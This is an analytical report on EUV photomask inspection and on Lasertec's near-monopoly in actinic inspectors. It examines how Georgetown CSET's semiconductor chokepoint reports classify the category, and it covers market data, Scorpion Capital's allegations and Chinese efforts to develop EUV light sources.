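# What CSET's semiconductor reports say about Lasertec and EUV mask inspection

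## What does EUV mask inspection do, and why would it matter to AI chips?

Mask inspection checks photomasks, the plates that carry circuit patterns, for flaws that would spoil the chips printed from them. The most advanced chips, including those that train and run AI models, are made with extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography, and EUV masks are unusually hard to inspect. Lasertec, a Japanese company, sells machines that inspect them. Between 2019 and 2021, Saif Khan and colleagues at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a think tank at Georgetown University, argued that the United States and its allies should restrict China's access to chipmaking inputs it could not make for itself, and they counted photomask inspection among those inputs. Lasertec's importance to that argument depends partly on what its machines can do that others cannot.

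### From blank to working mask

A chip is a stack of patterned layers, sometimes dozens. To pattern one layer, a lithography machine (a scanner) projects light from the mask onto a silicon wafer coated with photoresist, a chemical that dissolves where the light has struck it. Etching tools then carve the same pattern into the material below. *The Semiconductor Supply Chain* (Khan, Mann and Peterson, 2021) describes masks as transparent plates that light passes through. This description is wrong for EUV, though it is right for the next most advanced kind of lithography, ArF immersion, which uses light with a wavelength of 193 nanometres.

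EUV light has a wavelength of 13.5 nanometres, about a fourteenth that of the 193-nanometre light used in earlier scanners. Nearly everything absorbs it, including air and glass, so the scanner works in a vacuum and uses mirrors instead of lenses. The mask is also a mirror. *Searching For EUV Mask Defects*, a Semiconductor Engineering article written while chipmakers were still preparing EUV for production, describes the mask blank, the plate before it has a pattern, as having 40 to 50 alternating layers of silicon and molybdenum with a total thickness of 250 to 350 nanometres. A thin ruthenium cap covers these layers, and a tantalum-based absorber lies on top. The mask maker creates the pattern by removing parts of the absorber, so that the exposed areas reflect light onto the wafer and the remaining absorber keeps the rest of the wafer dark.

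A blank supplier makes this plate, inspects it and maps its flaws. The mask maker then shifts the pattern so that absorber covers as many of the flaws as possible, and writes it with an electron beam. Next, the mask maker inspects the patterned mask by comparing each chip's pattern with either a neighbouring copy on the same mask or the design file. If one large chip fills the whole mask, there is no neighbouring copy, so the mask maker has to use the design file.

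The mask shop then repairs the mask with an electron beam that etches away unwanted material at the nanometre scale. Thomas Scheruebl of the optics company Zeiss explains in Semiconductor Engineering's *Experts at the Table* that a review microscope (Zeiss calls its version AIMS) then lights the repaired spot with EUV under the same conditions as the scanner and records the image that a wafer would receive. An engineer compares this image with that of an undamaged stretch of the same pattern. The shop then inspects the mask again, and once more if it mounts a pellicle, a membrane that keeps particles off the surface. The chip factory inspects the mask when it arrives and at intervals while it is in use. In Semiconductor Engineering's *Mask Technology Faces A New Set Of Challenges*, the lithographer Harry Levinson calls this loop of inspecting, confirming and repairing the biggest technical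 bottleneck in mask technology.

"EUV mask inspection" can refer to several jobs. Blank inspection checks a plate for defects before it has a pattern, and patterned-mask inspection checks the finished plate. Defect review examines spots that an inspection has flagged, and repair alters the mask. Different machines do these jobs, and a firm may be the only supplier of one type and have several competitors in another.

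### One defect, every chip

The largest area an EUV scanner of the standard type can print in one exposure, its field, measures 26 by 33 millimetres, or 858 square millimetres. (The test mask in Sanapala, Cross and colleagues (2017), in *EUV reticle print verification with advanced broadband optical wafer inspection*, has the same 26-millimetre width.) The scanner prints one field, steps sideways and prints the next. Advanced factories use wafers 300 millimetres across. According to Khan and colleagues, these account for 99.7 percent of the capacity that can make chips at 45 nanometres or below. The number of fields on such a wafer cannot exceed

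π × 150² ÷ 858 ≈ 82.

Rectangles near the curved edge hang over it, and a plain grid leaves about 64 whole fields.

A particle that lands on the wafer ruins one chip. If it lands on the mask instead and is big enough to print, the scanner copies it into all 64 fields on the wafer, and on every wafer after that, until somebody notices. The share of chips affected depends on their size. The defect hits one chip in eight if each field holds eight small chips, and every chip if each field holds only one.

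AI chips are among the most vulnerable to mask defects because many are large and they need many masks. Intel, Samsung and TSMC make them with EUV at the 5-, 3- and 2-nanometre nodes, according to LaPedus's *Multibeam Debuts Next-Gen E-Beam Lithography Tool*, and the big ones nearly fill the exposure field. In Semiconductor Engineering's *Mask Complexity, Cost, And Change*, Levinson gives an 800-square-millimetre GPU, the type of processor most used for AI, as an example of a chip that needs protection from "killer defects". For illustration, suppose a chip needs 20 EUV masks and each has a 1 percent chance of carrying an undetected fatal defect. The chance that at least one does is then 1 − 0.99²⁰, or 18 percent.

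The example is a worst case in two respects. First, very small defects do not print every time. Sanapala and colleagues, from the American equipment maker KLA and the Belgian research centre imec, built defects of graded sizes into a mask and looked for each one in many fields. The largest printed at every location, the smallest at none, and some in between at 11 to 89 percent of them. Second, a defect that prints does not always ruin the chip. Memory chips have spare cells, as Levinson points out, and GPU makers can switch off a faulty block, though a mask defect would force them to switch off the same block in every chip.

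### Defects under the surface

EUV masks are unusual in that they can have flaws inside the mirror, which engineers call phase defects. A bump or pit on the plate beneath the multilayer, perhaps two nanometres high, distorts the layers above it. Light reflecting from a bump of height *h* travels 2*h* less than light reflecting from the flat mirror beside it, so the two waves are out of step by 2*h*/λ of a cycle, where λ is the wavelength. For a two-nanometre bump and EUV light, that is 4/13.5, or about 0.30, enough for interference between the waves to change the image on the wafer. For 193-nanometre light, the same bump gives only 4/193, or about 0.02.

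*Actinic patterned mask defect inspection for EUV lithography* (2019), by Miyai, Kohyama and colleagues, explains that light of other wavelengths also fades quickly inside the multilayer. All five authors worked at Lasertec, so the paper is partly a sales document, but that doesn't change the physics. It concludes that only 13.5-nanometre light finds all the phase defects that ruin chips. Inspection with the wavelength used for printing is called "actinic".

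### Four ways to find them

The oldest approach adapts the 193-nanometre machines that inspect ArF masks. Semiconductor Engineering's early article put the inspection time at three to five hours per mask. These machines find particles and pattern errors on the surface, within limits. Miyai and colleagues report that Lasertec's own 193-nanometre model can detect 40-nanometre absorber defects on masks for the 7-nanometre node. But in their side-by-side images, that type of tool shows no clear trace of a phase defect 200 nanometres wide and 2 nanometres high. Light at 193 nanometres also can't pass through a polysilicon pellicle, so the pellicle has to come off before inspection.

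Even so, longer-wavelength tools had done most EUV mask inspection up to 2024, as Min, Sung and colleagues, some of them Lasertec staff, acknowledge in *EUV mask inspection technologies with actinic tool for DRAM and logic lithography* (2024). This is evidence against the claim that a factory cannot make EUV chips at all without actinic inspection of patterned masks. Chipmakers could rely on longer-wavelength tools partly because the industry was already using actinic light one step earlier, to inspect mask blanks. By 2019, according to Miyai and colleagues, every supplier of EUV blanks qualified its product with an actinic blank inspection tool, which took 45 minutes a blank. A mask shop that knows where the buried defects are can hide many of them under absorber.

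Actinic inspection of the patterned mask looks for the remaining defects: phase defects that were not hidden, surface flaws too fine for 193-nanometre light, and anything that lands on the mask under its pellicle. Lasertec launched the first such machine, the ACTIS A150, in 2019. Miyai and colleagues show it detecting flaws of under 20 nanometres in 80-nanometre contact holes. By their simulations, flaws of that size change the printed feature by slightly less than the 10 percent that the industry treats as its limit. *EUV mask infrastructure and actinic pattern mask inspection* (Liang, Tezuka and colleagues, 2020) reports that at the mask shop of Intel, a customer, the actinic tool detected defects on 7- and 5-nanometre masks that neither 193-nanometre nor electron-beam machines could detect.

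A Lasertec sales director told Asia Electronics Industry's *Defying down cycle, Lasertec capitalizes on rapid proliferation of EUV equipment* that an ACTIS inspection takes about five hours, no longer than the slowest inspections with 193-nanometre tools. At that time the machine could only compare neighbouring chips, so it could not inspect a mask that holds a single large GPU. Lasertec later added comparison with the design file, and *Actinic pattern mask inspection for high-NA EUV lithography* lists single-chip masks among those the machine can inspect. In October 2025 Lasertec released a version for chip factories that is three times as fast as the A150 (Lasertec, 2025).

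Cost is a bigger problem. In the *Mask Complexity* discussion, Christopher Progler of the mask maker Photronics says that actinic inspection tools are very expensive and work only on EUV masks, of which there are few, so each inspection costs a lot. Inspecting through a pellicle is also more useful to some customers than to others. Micron, a memory maker, told the same panel that it does without pellicles because they slow the scanner too much. Levinson thought a maker of large GPUs would probably want one. By that reasoning, actinic inspection is most useful for the chips that AI depends on.

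The newest scanners have a higher numerical aperture ("high-NA"), so their optics gather light over a wider range of angles and print finer detail. To keep up, inspection tools must also use wider angles, but the mask's multilayer reflects less light at those angles, which reduces contrast. Levinson describes this problem in Semiconductor Engineering's *Curvilinear Masks Push The Limits Of Inspection And Metrology*. *Actinic mask inspection for the era of high-numerical aperture extreme ultraviolet lithography* (Liang, Miyai and colleagues, 2024) describes Lasertec's response, an upgraded actinic tool released in 2023 with new optics, light source and detector.

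Electron beams offer the finest resolution, down to three nanometres or less according to an early Semiconductor Engineering account. But they probe the surface, and Sanapala and colleagues warn that they may miss phase defects, as 193-nanometre light does. They are also slow, though making them faster would not help them detect buried defects. A single beam takes far too long to cover a mask, and a machine with many beams has to separate the electrons returning from each, which Levinson calls a very hard problem. Rohilla, Aupperle and colleagues at KLA (2023) are more optimistic. They state in *Multi-column e-beam inspection system for advanced EUV reticles* that their design overcomes the old throughput gap and that KLA has shipped several systems. In the later discussion, Levinson still described a "major throughput issue". He may have meant the whole class of machine, and neither side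 gives hours per mask, so the disagreement is hard to settle.

In the last method, called a "print check", the factory prints a test wafer and inspects that instead of the mask, looking for flaws that recur at the same place in field after field. Any defect found this way is by definition one that prints, and phase defects are included. But defects can be hard to detect on the wafer. When Sanapala and colleagues first tried this on one type of photoresist, a 38-nanometre defect barely rose above the noise, with a signal-to-noise ratio of 1.2. After they changed the material under the resist, the ratio rose to 4.2 and the count of unplanned recurring defects on the same mask went from 29 to 50, so the original set-up had missed at least 21 real defects. Print checks also take up scanner time and lengthen the factory's cycle. Jed Rankin of the chipmaker GlobalFoundries told Semiconductor Engineering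 that they were viable for early production but "not something sustainable long term".

Actinic patterned-mask inspection has partial substitutes. A chipmaker without it could buy well-inspected blanks, check the surface by other means and print test wafers, but this would take more time and some defects would get through. These problems would be worst for very large chips.

### Lasertec, CSET and Saif Khan

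Lasertec specialises in optical inspection and measurement. It calls its approach a "global niche strategy", which means looking for small markets where it can take a high share at high margins. It leaves most manufacturing to subcontractors, and roughly 70 percent of its staff are engineers. Its actinic work goes back to a Japanese research project that began in 2001, 18 years before the ACTIS launch.

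Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology opened in January 2019 as part of the Walsh School of Foreign Service. It studies the security effects of new technologies and writes for policymakers.

Khan, a research fellow at CSET, had degrees in physics and law and had worked for about a decade as an intellectual property lawyer. According to *Saif Khan*, a profile from the Institute for Progress, the think tank where he is now a fellow, he later became Director for Technology and National Security at the White House National Security Council, where his work included semiconductors. He was then Counselor for Critical and Emerging Technologies to the Secretary of Commerce, whose department administers most American export controls on chip technology. He has also advised the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party. His CSET papers are therefore worth reading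 as more than academic proposals, although we can't tell from his posts alone which later rules he shaped.

### What CSET means by a chokepoint

Khan, Mann and Peterson call an item a "chokepoint" if advanced chip production needs it and only the United States and its allies produce it. In practice, they use the term where they rate China's own capability as low, minimal or absent. CSET's *Securing Semiconductor Supply Chains*, Khan's companion paper, sets the same two conditions and adds "for now".

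Neither condition concerns the number of firms, which Khan and colleagues mention only in an endnote on what makes a chokepoint more robust: the item is tangible and hard to copy, it is expensive, making it takes tacit know-how, and few firms supply it. A lone supplier would make a chokepoint stronger, but an item can qualify without one. For example, they call 300-millimetre wafers and the equipment for making them a significant chokepoint for China, even though their list of leading wafer producers has two firms in Japan and one each in Taiwan, Germany and South Korea.

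## What do the CSET reports say about Lasertec?

Lasertec's name appears only once in the three reports on chip supply chains that Khan wrote or co-wrote for CSET between December 2019 and January 2021. It is second in a list of four firms in one row of a table. Khan writes slightly more about the kind of machine Lasertec sells, which he calls "photomask inspection and repair" and counts as a chokepoint. He never describes Lasertec as the sole supplier of EUV mask inspection machines or treats EUV mask inspection as a separate category.

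### One row in one table

*The Semiconductor Supply Chain* lists Lasertec in a table of process control equipment. Khan and colleagues put the 2019 world market for photomask inspection and repair at $0.94 billion. They name the leading firms as KLA, Lasertec, Zeiss, Applied Materials (an American equipment maker) and unnamed "others". They report that Chinese firms have no capability and no market share in this category.

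According to the three sentences of accompanying text, Japan, Germany and the United States make almost all of these tools, which resemble wafer inspection tools "such as microscopes". China makes none, so the category is a chokepoint.

Khan and colleagues offer no further argument and give no market share for any of the four firms. The order of the names doesn't indicate the shares either, since the table lists an American firm first and the text lists Japan first. "Almost all" is a little looser than their own definition of a chokepoint, which allows only American and allied makers. The remaining makers are presumably in other allied countries, because the table has China at zero, but they don't identify them.

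The comparison with microscopes suits older masks better than EUV masks. A machine that inspects a mask with EUV light needs its own EUV source and, like a scanner, uses mirrors. Neither the row nor the text mentions EUV. The report distinguishes the masks in an endnote to its chapter on materials, where masks for older lithography are described as chrome on glass and EUV masks as using silicon and molybdenum, but it doesn't apply that distinction to the machines that inspect them.

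### How high the category ranks

The earliest of the three reports, Khan's *Maintaining the AI Chip Competitive Advantage of the United States* (2019), doesn't mention mask inspection. Khan calls lithography equipment the "primary choke-point" in China's supply of AI chips. Process control, which Khan doesn't break down further, is a secondary choke-point, along with the tools that deposit and etch material on the wafer. American and Japanese companies dominate all three of these secondary categories.

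In an endnote, Khan warns that EUV may reduce the role of etching and process control equipment and so hurt American toolmakers. He seems to have had wafers in mind more than masks. The warning makes sense for wafers because EUV can print in one exposure a pattern that older scanners need several exposures to print, which leaves fewer intermediate steps to check. But EUV increased the role of inspection for masks, because buried defects made them harder to inspect.

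By January 2021 CSET's argument included mask inspection, but Khan and colleagues classify it inconsistently. They open their chapter on equipment by calling lithography tools China's most critical chokepoint, and they count photomask inspection and repair tools among them. In the next sentence they list "wafer and photomask inspection" among the other, less critical chokepoints, and their detailed table puts photomask inspection under process control.

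CSET's companion paper, *Securing Semiconductor Supply Chains*, lists mask inspection tools under lithography, in an appendix that covers chokepoints without naming firms. Khan classifies them there as chipmaking equipment. He uses "mask-making equipment" only for the electron-beam and laser machines that write patterns onto masks, so his discussion of mask-making tools does not cover inspection.

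Khan treats mask inspection as less important than the EUV scanner, although it appears only three rows below the scanner in the appendix. He explains in the main text that the appendix extends his list to "additional, less important chokepoints", and there he refers only to "metrology and inspection tools" in general, never to masks.

The companion paper also has a table of key firms, with their market shares and their dependence on Chinese customers. Six of them make chipmaking equipment: ASML, the Dutch company that makes EUV scanners; Tokyo Electron and Nikon of Japan; and Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA of the United States. Khan had listed the same six in 2019. Lasertec is missing, but the omission tells us about its size and nothing else. Nikon, the smallest of the six, had about 2 percent of the equipment market. Khan and colleagues' figures for 2019 put total equipment sales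 at about $77 billion. If Lasertec had collected every dollar spent on mask inspection and repair that year, its share would have been

0.94 ÷ 77 ≈ 1.2 percent.

When these reports single out an inspection firm, it is KLA, which Khan and colleagues note controls a majority of the process control market by itself. In the companion paper, Khan considers whether Japanese firms might replace American equipment if the United States restricted its use too aggressively. He thinks this would be a "tall order" for the next decade, and gives metrology and inspection as an example of American dominance. He is probably right about inspection as a whole, but less obviously right about EUV mask inspection, where one of the firms he lists is Japanese and was already selling a machine that used EUV light.

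CSET's later reports add little about Lasertec. *Preserving the Chokepoints* (2022), which concerns the risk of equipment production moving out of the United States, does not include Lasertec in its list of the ten largest equipment makers. *Inside Beijing's Chipmaking Offensive* (July 2025) does not discuss mask inspection.

### A small market, and how a monopoly would look in it

The rows of the process control table add up to about $6.6 billion, and mask inspection and repair makes up roughly 14 percent of that. The market for wafer defect inspection is three times as large. Mask inspection and repair is also less than a third the size of the EUV scanner market, and about 1.4 percent of all spending on chip factory equipment, which Khan and colleagues put at $66.4 billion, including a share of service revenue.

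Spending on a type of tool is a poor measure of how much a factory needs it. Khan and colleagues rank process control tools "among the most essential and valuable tools after lithography tools", although factories spend much less on them than on deposition or etching tools. A mask inspection machine can be indispensable and still account for little revenue, because a factory needs far fewer masks than wafers and so needs few machines to check them.

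The following rows from Khan and colleagues' tables show where they place mask inspection and how they record a market with only one leading supplier.

| Equipment | World market, 2019 | Firms listed |
|---|---|---|
| ArF immersion scanners | $5.8 billion | ASML, Nikon |
| EUV scanners | $3.1 billion | ASML |
| Wafer defect inspection | $3 billion | KLA, Applied Materials, Hitachi, ASML, two Chinese firms, others |
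| Photomask inspection and repair | $0.94 billion | KLA, Lasertec, Zeiss, Applied Materials, others |
| Electron-beam mask writers | $0.49 billion | NuFlare, JEOL, Applied Materials, Vistec |
| Structural inspection of wafers | $17 million | Thermo Fisher |
| Electrical instruments for wafers | $7 million | Onto Innovation |
| Wafer marking systems | $0.5 million | ESI |

Four of these rows name a single company and no "others". For EUV scanners, CSET also states in the text that ASML is the exclusive producer. CSET therefore had a way to record a sole supplier and used it even for a market worth half a million dollars, but did not use it for Lasertec. So Lasertec had competitors in the category as CSET defined it, though the row does not show whether any of them competed with it on EUV masks.

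Only the United States makes wafer marking machines, which use a laser to put identifying marks on wafers. Khan and colleagues don't worry about them, because the machines are simple and cheap and other countries, including China, could readily develop their own. So in their analysis, having only one supplier is not enough to make an item matter. Even if they had known in 2021 that Lasertec had no rival in EUV mask inspection, they would still have wanted to know how long a Chinese firm would need to copy the machine.

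### Why the data could not reveal an EUV monopoly

Khan and colleagues took most of their equipment figures from VLSI Research, a market research firm, and judged Chinese capability themselves. Their rows can be no more specific than the categories in the data, and some are much more specific than others. Scanners and steppers (the older machines that do the same job) have separate rows for EUV, ArF immersion, dry ArF and two older types of light, while all mask inspection tools share one row.

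According to an endnote, ASML controls over 85 percent of the combined market for scanners and steppers, and Nikon and Canon have virtually all of the rest. A table with one row for all of these machines would therefore have listed ASML, Nikon, Canon and the small Chinese maker SMEE, and would not have shown that ASML has a complete monopoly on the most advanced machines.

The mask row covers repair as well as inspection, and it covers masks of every generation. Zeiss, for example, makes the review microscope that checks a spot after repair, so its presence in the list does not show that a mask shop could buy an inspection machine from Zeiss instead of Lasertec. The row also includes non-EUV masks, such as those that SMIC, China's leading chipmaker, makes for its own chips at 28 nanometres and above, according to Khan and colleagues. If no Chinese firm makes inspection tools, as they also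 report, SMIC must check even those masks with imported machines. China did depend on foreign mask inspection in 2019, but most of that dependence need not have been on Lasertec.

Knowing Lasertec's exact share of the category would not solve the problem. Let *w* be the part of the category's revenue that comes from EUV inspection, *E* Lasertec's share of that part, and *R* its share of everything else. Its share of the whole category is then

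*S* = *wE* + (1 − *w*)*R*.

Suppose EUV inspection brings in a tenth of the revenue. If Lasertec has all of the EUV business and 20 percent of the rest, its overall share is 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.20, or 28 percent. If it has only 20 percent of the EUV business and 29 percent of the rest, its overall share is 0.02 + 0.9 × 0.29, which is also about 28 percent. So even with both the overall share and EUV's portion of revenue, we couldn't tell whether Lasertec has a monopoly on EUV inspection or only a small part of it. CSET's row has even less information, since it gives neither *S* nor *w*.

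Sorting revenue by country has a similar drawback. Khan and colleagues assign each firm's sales to the country where it is headquartered, and they warn that this may not fully capture what a country can do because many American firms, for instance, have large operations in China. Under this method, all of Lasertec's sales count as Japanese, even though subcontractors do most of its manufacturing. The method does not show who supplies the parts, or where. In CSET's companion paper, Khan traces the EUV scanner's light source to ASML's American subsidiary Cymer, its mirrors to Zeiss and its lasers to another German firm, Trumpf. He gives no equivalent breakdown for a mask inspection machine.

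CSET's $0.94 billion figure is for 2019, the year Lasertec launched ACTIS, so it includes at most the first few months of that machine's sales.

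## Is Lasertec the only supplier of EUV mask inspection?

Lasertec is the only known seller of actinic inspectors for patterned EUV masks and probably the only seller of actinic inspectors for blanks, although much of the evidence for this comes from Lasertec itself. It is not the only supplier of EUV mask inspection overall. KLA also sells machines that inspect EUV masks with longer wavelengths or with electrons, and Zeiss sells the tools for review and repair.

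### The market, job by job

Lasertec released ABICS, its actinic blank inspector, in 2017. Envalith, a company-data site, calls it the first inspection and review system for EUV mask blanks. Compalyze (2026), which uses AI to compile company profiles from public information, calls it the industry standard. Neither source names a competitor or rules one out. Blank makers had all adopted actinic inspection by 2019, two years after the launch, which is consistent with a single seller. Lasertec also makes MAGICS, which inspects blanks with longer-wavelength light. The newest version outputs the coordinates of each defect, which a mask maker needs in order to hide defects under absorber.

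The evidence is better for ACTIS, the machine for patterned masks that Lasertec launched in 2019. Lasertec's Korean sales director, Lim Choon Gap, told Asia Electronics Industry that ACTIS was "the world's sole" machine for inspecting patterned masks with EUV light. He has an interest in saying so, but two outside sources support him. Hutcheson's *EUV is changing Fab Economics. The Forecasting Problem*, an analyst's note for the research firm TechInsights from around mid-2022, reports that KLA had chosen not to build such a machine. Two years later, Sloan's (2024) Fortune story, *Short-seller Scorpion Capital accuses Japan's most actively traded company*, reported that KLA was planning an EUV inspection machine that could roughly replace Lasertec's. Fortune updated the story the next day to clarify that KLA had not yet released the machine commercially. KLA may have done so since June 2024.

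No source in this debate gives Lasertec's market share as a percentage. Lim (2024), in *This little-known Japanese company is a key player*, another Fortune article, says Lasertec has a "near-monopoly" in EUV inspection, but wrongly describes its tools as checking chips rather than masks. The same article quotes Lucy Chen of JL Advisory Group, a Taiwanese research firm, who rates Lasertec's systems above its competitors', which suggests she thinks it has some. Lasertec says that some of its systems are "one-of-a-kind" and that others have a high market share, but gives no figures.

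The competitors Chen mentions are easiest to find in non-actinic inspection. Lasertec sells a 193-nanometre machine, MATRICS, for EUV masks without a pellicle. KLA also sells 193-nanometre machines, as well as multi-column electron-beam systems. Hutcheson says KLA had dominated mask inspection as a whole for four decades, but we can't tell from that how the two firms divide EUV mask inspection.

For mask review and repair, Zeiss sells the AIMS microscope and electron-beam repair tools, while Lasertec sells no repair tool. Samsung has developed its own EUV review system, according to *国产量检测要开始用EUV了* (roughly, "Chinese-made inspection tools are starting to use EUV"), published by the Chinese outlet TMTPost in August 2026. Samsung uses it to verify repairs and to check that a shifted pattern has hidden a defect. A chipmaker can more plausibly build a review tool than an inspection tool, because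 a review tool doesn't have to search the whole mask.

| Job | Known sellers | Best evidence on market position | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actinic blank inspection | Lasertec (ABICS, 2017) | First on the market; industry standard | Envalith and Compalyze, both company profiles |
| Actinic patterned-mask inspection | Lasertec (ACTIS, 2019) | Sole seller; no KLA machine on sale by June 2024 | Lasertec; independently Hutcheson and Sloan |
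| Non-actinic inspection of EUV masks | KLA, Lasertec (MATRICS) | KLA long dominant in mask inspection of all kinds | Hutcheson, independent |
| Defect review and repair | Zeiss; Samsung for its own use | No share available | – |

### Why KLA stood aside

KLA had good reason to defend mask inspection because, in Hutcheson's account, its hold on masks had led to its dominance of wafer inspection, a far more lucrative business. EUV gave competitors a chance to enter the market, because chipmakers wanted an actinic inspector and KLA had chosen not to develop one. Lasertec built one, called ACTIS, and by the time of Hutcheson's note had orders for it extending into the following year.

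KLA argued at a metrology conference that chipmakers would do better to print a wafer and inspect that instead of the mask. Hutcheson asked, "WHAT was KLA thinking?" He recalled that when chipmakers first tried to use steppers in production, defects repeated in every field and left them with no working chips, so both mask shops and chip factories had bought mask inspectors ever since.

KLA may have had a commercial reason to recommend print checks, though this is a guess. A factory that relies on print checks needs more wafer inspection, a market KLA leads, while an actinic inspector would have taken years to develop for a handful of customers. Lasertec's papers on the need for EUV light likewise favor the products it sells.

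### Three customers and an uneven order book

Lasertec was small when CSET collected its data. Lasertec's *有価証券報告書* (2024), its annual securities report, gives total sales of ¥42.6 billion for the year to June 2020, or about $0.39 billion at the exchange rate of the time. CSET put the market for mask inspection and repair at $0.94 billion in 2019. Even if Lasertec had sold only mask inspection equipment, it would have had roughly two-fifths of that market, though the two periods overlap by only six months.

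Sales then grew fivefold, to ¥213.5 billion in the year to June 2024. They peaked at ¥251.5 billion a year later, according to Quartr's *Lasertec (6920) Q4 2025 earnings summary* (2025). Lasertec's *Business Report* (2026) shows them falling 8.3 percent to ¥230.5 billion in the year to June 2026. These totals also include non-EUV sales. For example, one of Lasertec's new products that year inspects masks for chips at 90 to 250 nanometres and above.

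Envalith attributes 79.5 percent of Lasertec's sales to three chipmakers: Intel (33.3 percent), TSMC (26.3 percent) and Samsung (19.9 percent). The amounts match those for the year to June 2025. These are also the companies that make advanced processors with EUV, so Lasertec has the customers one would expect of an indispensable supplier. It also has very few customers, so any one of them can disrupt its sales for the year by postponing a purchase.

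Lasertec's orders fell 61.4 percent in the year to June 2025, to ¥105.2 billion, and Quartr attributes the fall mainly to sluggish demand for ACTIS. Sales still reached a record that year because Lasertec was delivering machines ordered earlier. Orders recovered to ¥237.5 billion in the year to June 2026. Quartr's *Lasertec Q4 2026 earnings summary* (2026) credits ACTIS and MATRICS in particular, and puts the backlog at ¥322.9 billion, or about 17 months of sales at that year's rate. Lasertec forecasts sales of ¥290 billion for the year to June 2027.

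Lasertec said sales slumped because mask shops had finished their first round of buying, Investing.com reported in *Lasertec reports strong Q1 results, exceeding market expectations*. The company expected chip factories to buy next, during 2026, and designed the faster A200HiT version of ACTIS for them.

### The short seller's allegations

On 5 June 2024, Scorpion Capital, an American short seller that stood to gain if Lasertec's shares fell, alleged that ACTIS was defective, with a "fatally flawed EUV light source", and that Lasertec had hidden this from investors. It called the announced successor, the A300, a hoax. Citing interviews with leaders at Lasertec's main customers, it claimed that TSMC was so exasperated that it had stopped buying Lasertec's EUV machines. It also accused Lasertec of inflating its profits by overvaluing inventory.

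Lasertec replied the same day with *Statement Regarding Some Report in Circulation* (2024), which denies improper accounting and does not mention the machine. The next day the company published sales and orders by product, which showed steady growth in ACTIS orders, according to *JPMorgan maintains neutral rating on Lasertec shares amid controversy* (2024).

The evidence so far does not support Scorpion's accusation of accounting fraud. GMT Research, a firm that specialises in corporate accounts, concludes in *Lasertec Corp. (6920 JP)* (2024) that Scorpion did not prove fraud. It adds that an independent investigation commissioned by Lasertec found no irregularities in work-in-progress inventory, the main target of the allegation. GMT shared Scorpion's concern about high inventory and falling customer advances, which it took as a sign that demand was weaker than expected. Orders collapsed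 the following year, which suggests that GMT was right about demand.

The charge against the machine is harder to judge. ACTIS orders could have slumped because customers disliked the machine or because mask shops had bought enough for the time being. The recovery in 2026 favours the second explanation, since chipmakers probably wouldn't have led it by ordering a machine that didn't work. Intel's mask shop had also used an actinic tool to find defects that other machines missed. But none of this shows how often the light source fails. Although TSMC accounted for 26.3 percent of Lasertec's sales in the year after the allegation, this doesn't refute the claim that it had stopped ordering EUV machines, because the money could have come from earlier orders, servicing or other products.

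### Chinese work on EUV inspection

Chinese developers are mostly still working on the light source. TMTPost describes them as start-ups and university spin-offs that are still far from turning laboratory prototypes into volume production. Langdao Technology, founded in 2024, builds on work at Tsinghua University and makes EUV light by firing a laser at tin droplets. Yunqi Jiyao, which is developing a compact plasma source, raised its first outside funding in February 2026. Huaxin Jiguang opened in Shanghai in August 2025, and its founder, Lin Nan, had spent years in ASML's research department.

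Some academic work is closer to an actual inspection tool. Researchers at Huazhong University of Science and Technology have proposed a method that first scans the mask quickly for scattered EUV light, then examines the suspicious spots at high resolution. The second step uses coherent diffraction imaging, which records the pattern of light coming off the mask and reconstructs the image by computer, without a lens or imaging mirror.

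Small EUV sources that convert ordinary laser pulses in a gas still deliver only milliwatts to watts, which TMTPost considers too little for large production lines. Tin-droplet sources are more powerful but need droplets whose diameters vary by less than half a micrometre. A developer must then show that the finished machine works with scanners, photoresists and a working chip process. That is difficult in China because the Dutch government has blocked exports of ASML's EUV scanners there since 2019.

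### How robust a chokepoint?

CSET's endnote lists four criteria: being hard to copy, being expensive, depending on tacit know-how, and having few suppliers. Lasertec's actinic machines meet some of these much better than others.

Lasertec's machines are hard to copy. Lasertec took 18 years to get from its first actinic research to ACTIS, and five years later KLA, with four decades in the business, still had no rival on sale. But a competitor could use a different design. The Paul Scherrer Institute in Switzerland is developing RESCAN, a lensless tool meant to inspect a whole EUV mask in seven hours, compared with about five for ACTIS, and to find defects smaller than 10 by 10 nanometres. A lensless tool doesn't need very precise imaging optics, which are among the hardest parts to make, but it still needs a good light source.

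The cost of competing with Lasertec is a bigger barrier for companies than for governments. The machines are very expensive to buy, and Lasertec expects to spend ¥20 billion (about $130 million) on research and development in the year to June 2027. A private rival might hesitate to match that for so few customers. Khan estimated China's chip subsidies at $15 billion a year, so the Chinese state could afford Lasertec's research budget many times over. But only 8 percent of the initial $12.7 billion in subsidies that he broke down went to equipment and materials, about $1 billion for everything from scanners to photoresist.

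There is a good case that tacit know-how matters. Lasertec assembles its prototypes in-house before subcontractors take over production. Services brought in ¥58.6 billion in the year to June 2026, a quarter of its sales, so buyers evidently still need people who understand the machines after purchase. But people can take know-how with them, as Lin's move from ASML to a Shanghai start-up shows, and Lasertec's subcontractors must have some of it too.

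Lasertec meets Khan's criterion of few suppliers because it is the only one. Khan adds that a chokepoint is more robust when suppliers are scarce because of natural economic forces, such as economies of scale and the capital needed to enter the market. This partly applies to ACTIS, because a second seller would have to split a small and erratic market. But KLA stayed out by choice and could change its mind. A KLA machine would end Lasertec's monopoly without giving China an independent source, since KLA is American.

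A change in mask size may also give competitors another opening. *TSMC, ASML's 2031 photomask target puts High NA EUV suppliers on the clock* (Huang, 2026, DIGITIMES) reports that ASML and TSMC plan to replace today's 6-inch masks with 12-inch ones for high-NA scanners. TSMC aims to have a pilot line by 2031 and to be fully ready by 2033. Inspection machines will have to handle the larger masks, so Lasertec and any challengers will have to do redesign work at the same time.

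### Only seller, or indispensable?

A monopoly on ACTIS-type machines is a monopoly on one way of finding defects. How much chipmakers need it depends on what they would lose by doing without. Suppose the next-best method costs *C* per mask and lets through defects that cost the factory *L* on average, while actinic inspection lets through defects that cost only *A*. A sensible buyer will then pay at most

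*C* + *L* − *A*

for an actinic inspection. If the substitutes are nearly as good, *L* is close to *A*, and the only seller in the world still can't charge much more than *C*.

Lasertec's operating profit was 45.7 percent of its sales in the year to June 2026. That suggests its customers find the alternatives considerably worse, though the figure covers the whole company, including services and products that have competitors. How much worse the alternatives are also depends on the customer, as *L* is small for a memory maker and large for a maker of GPUs that fill the mask.

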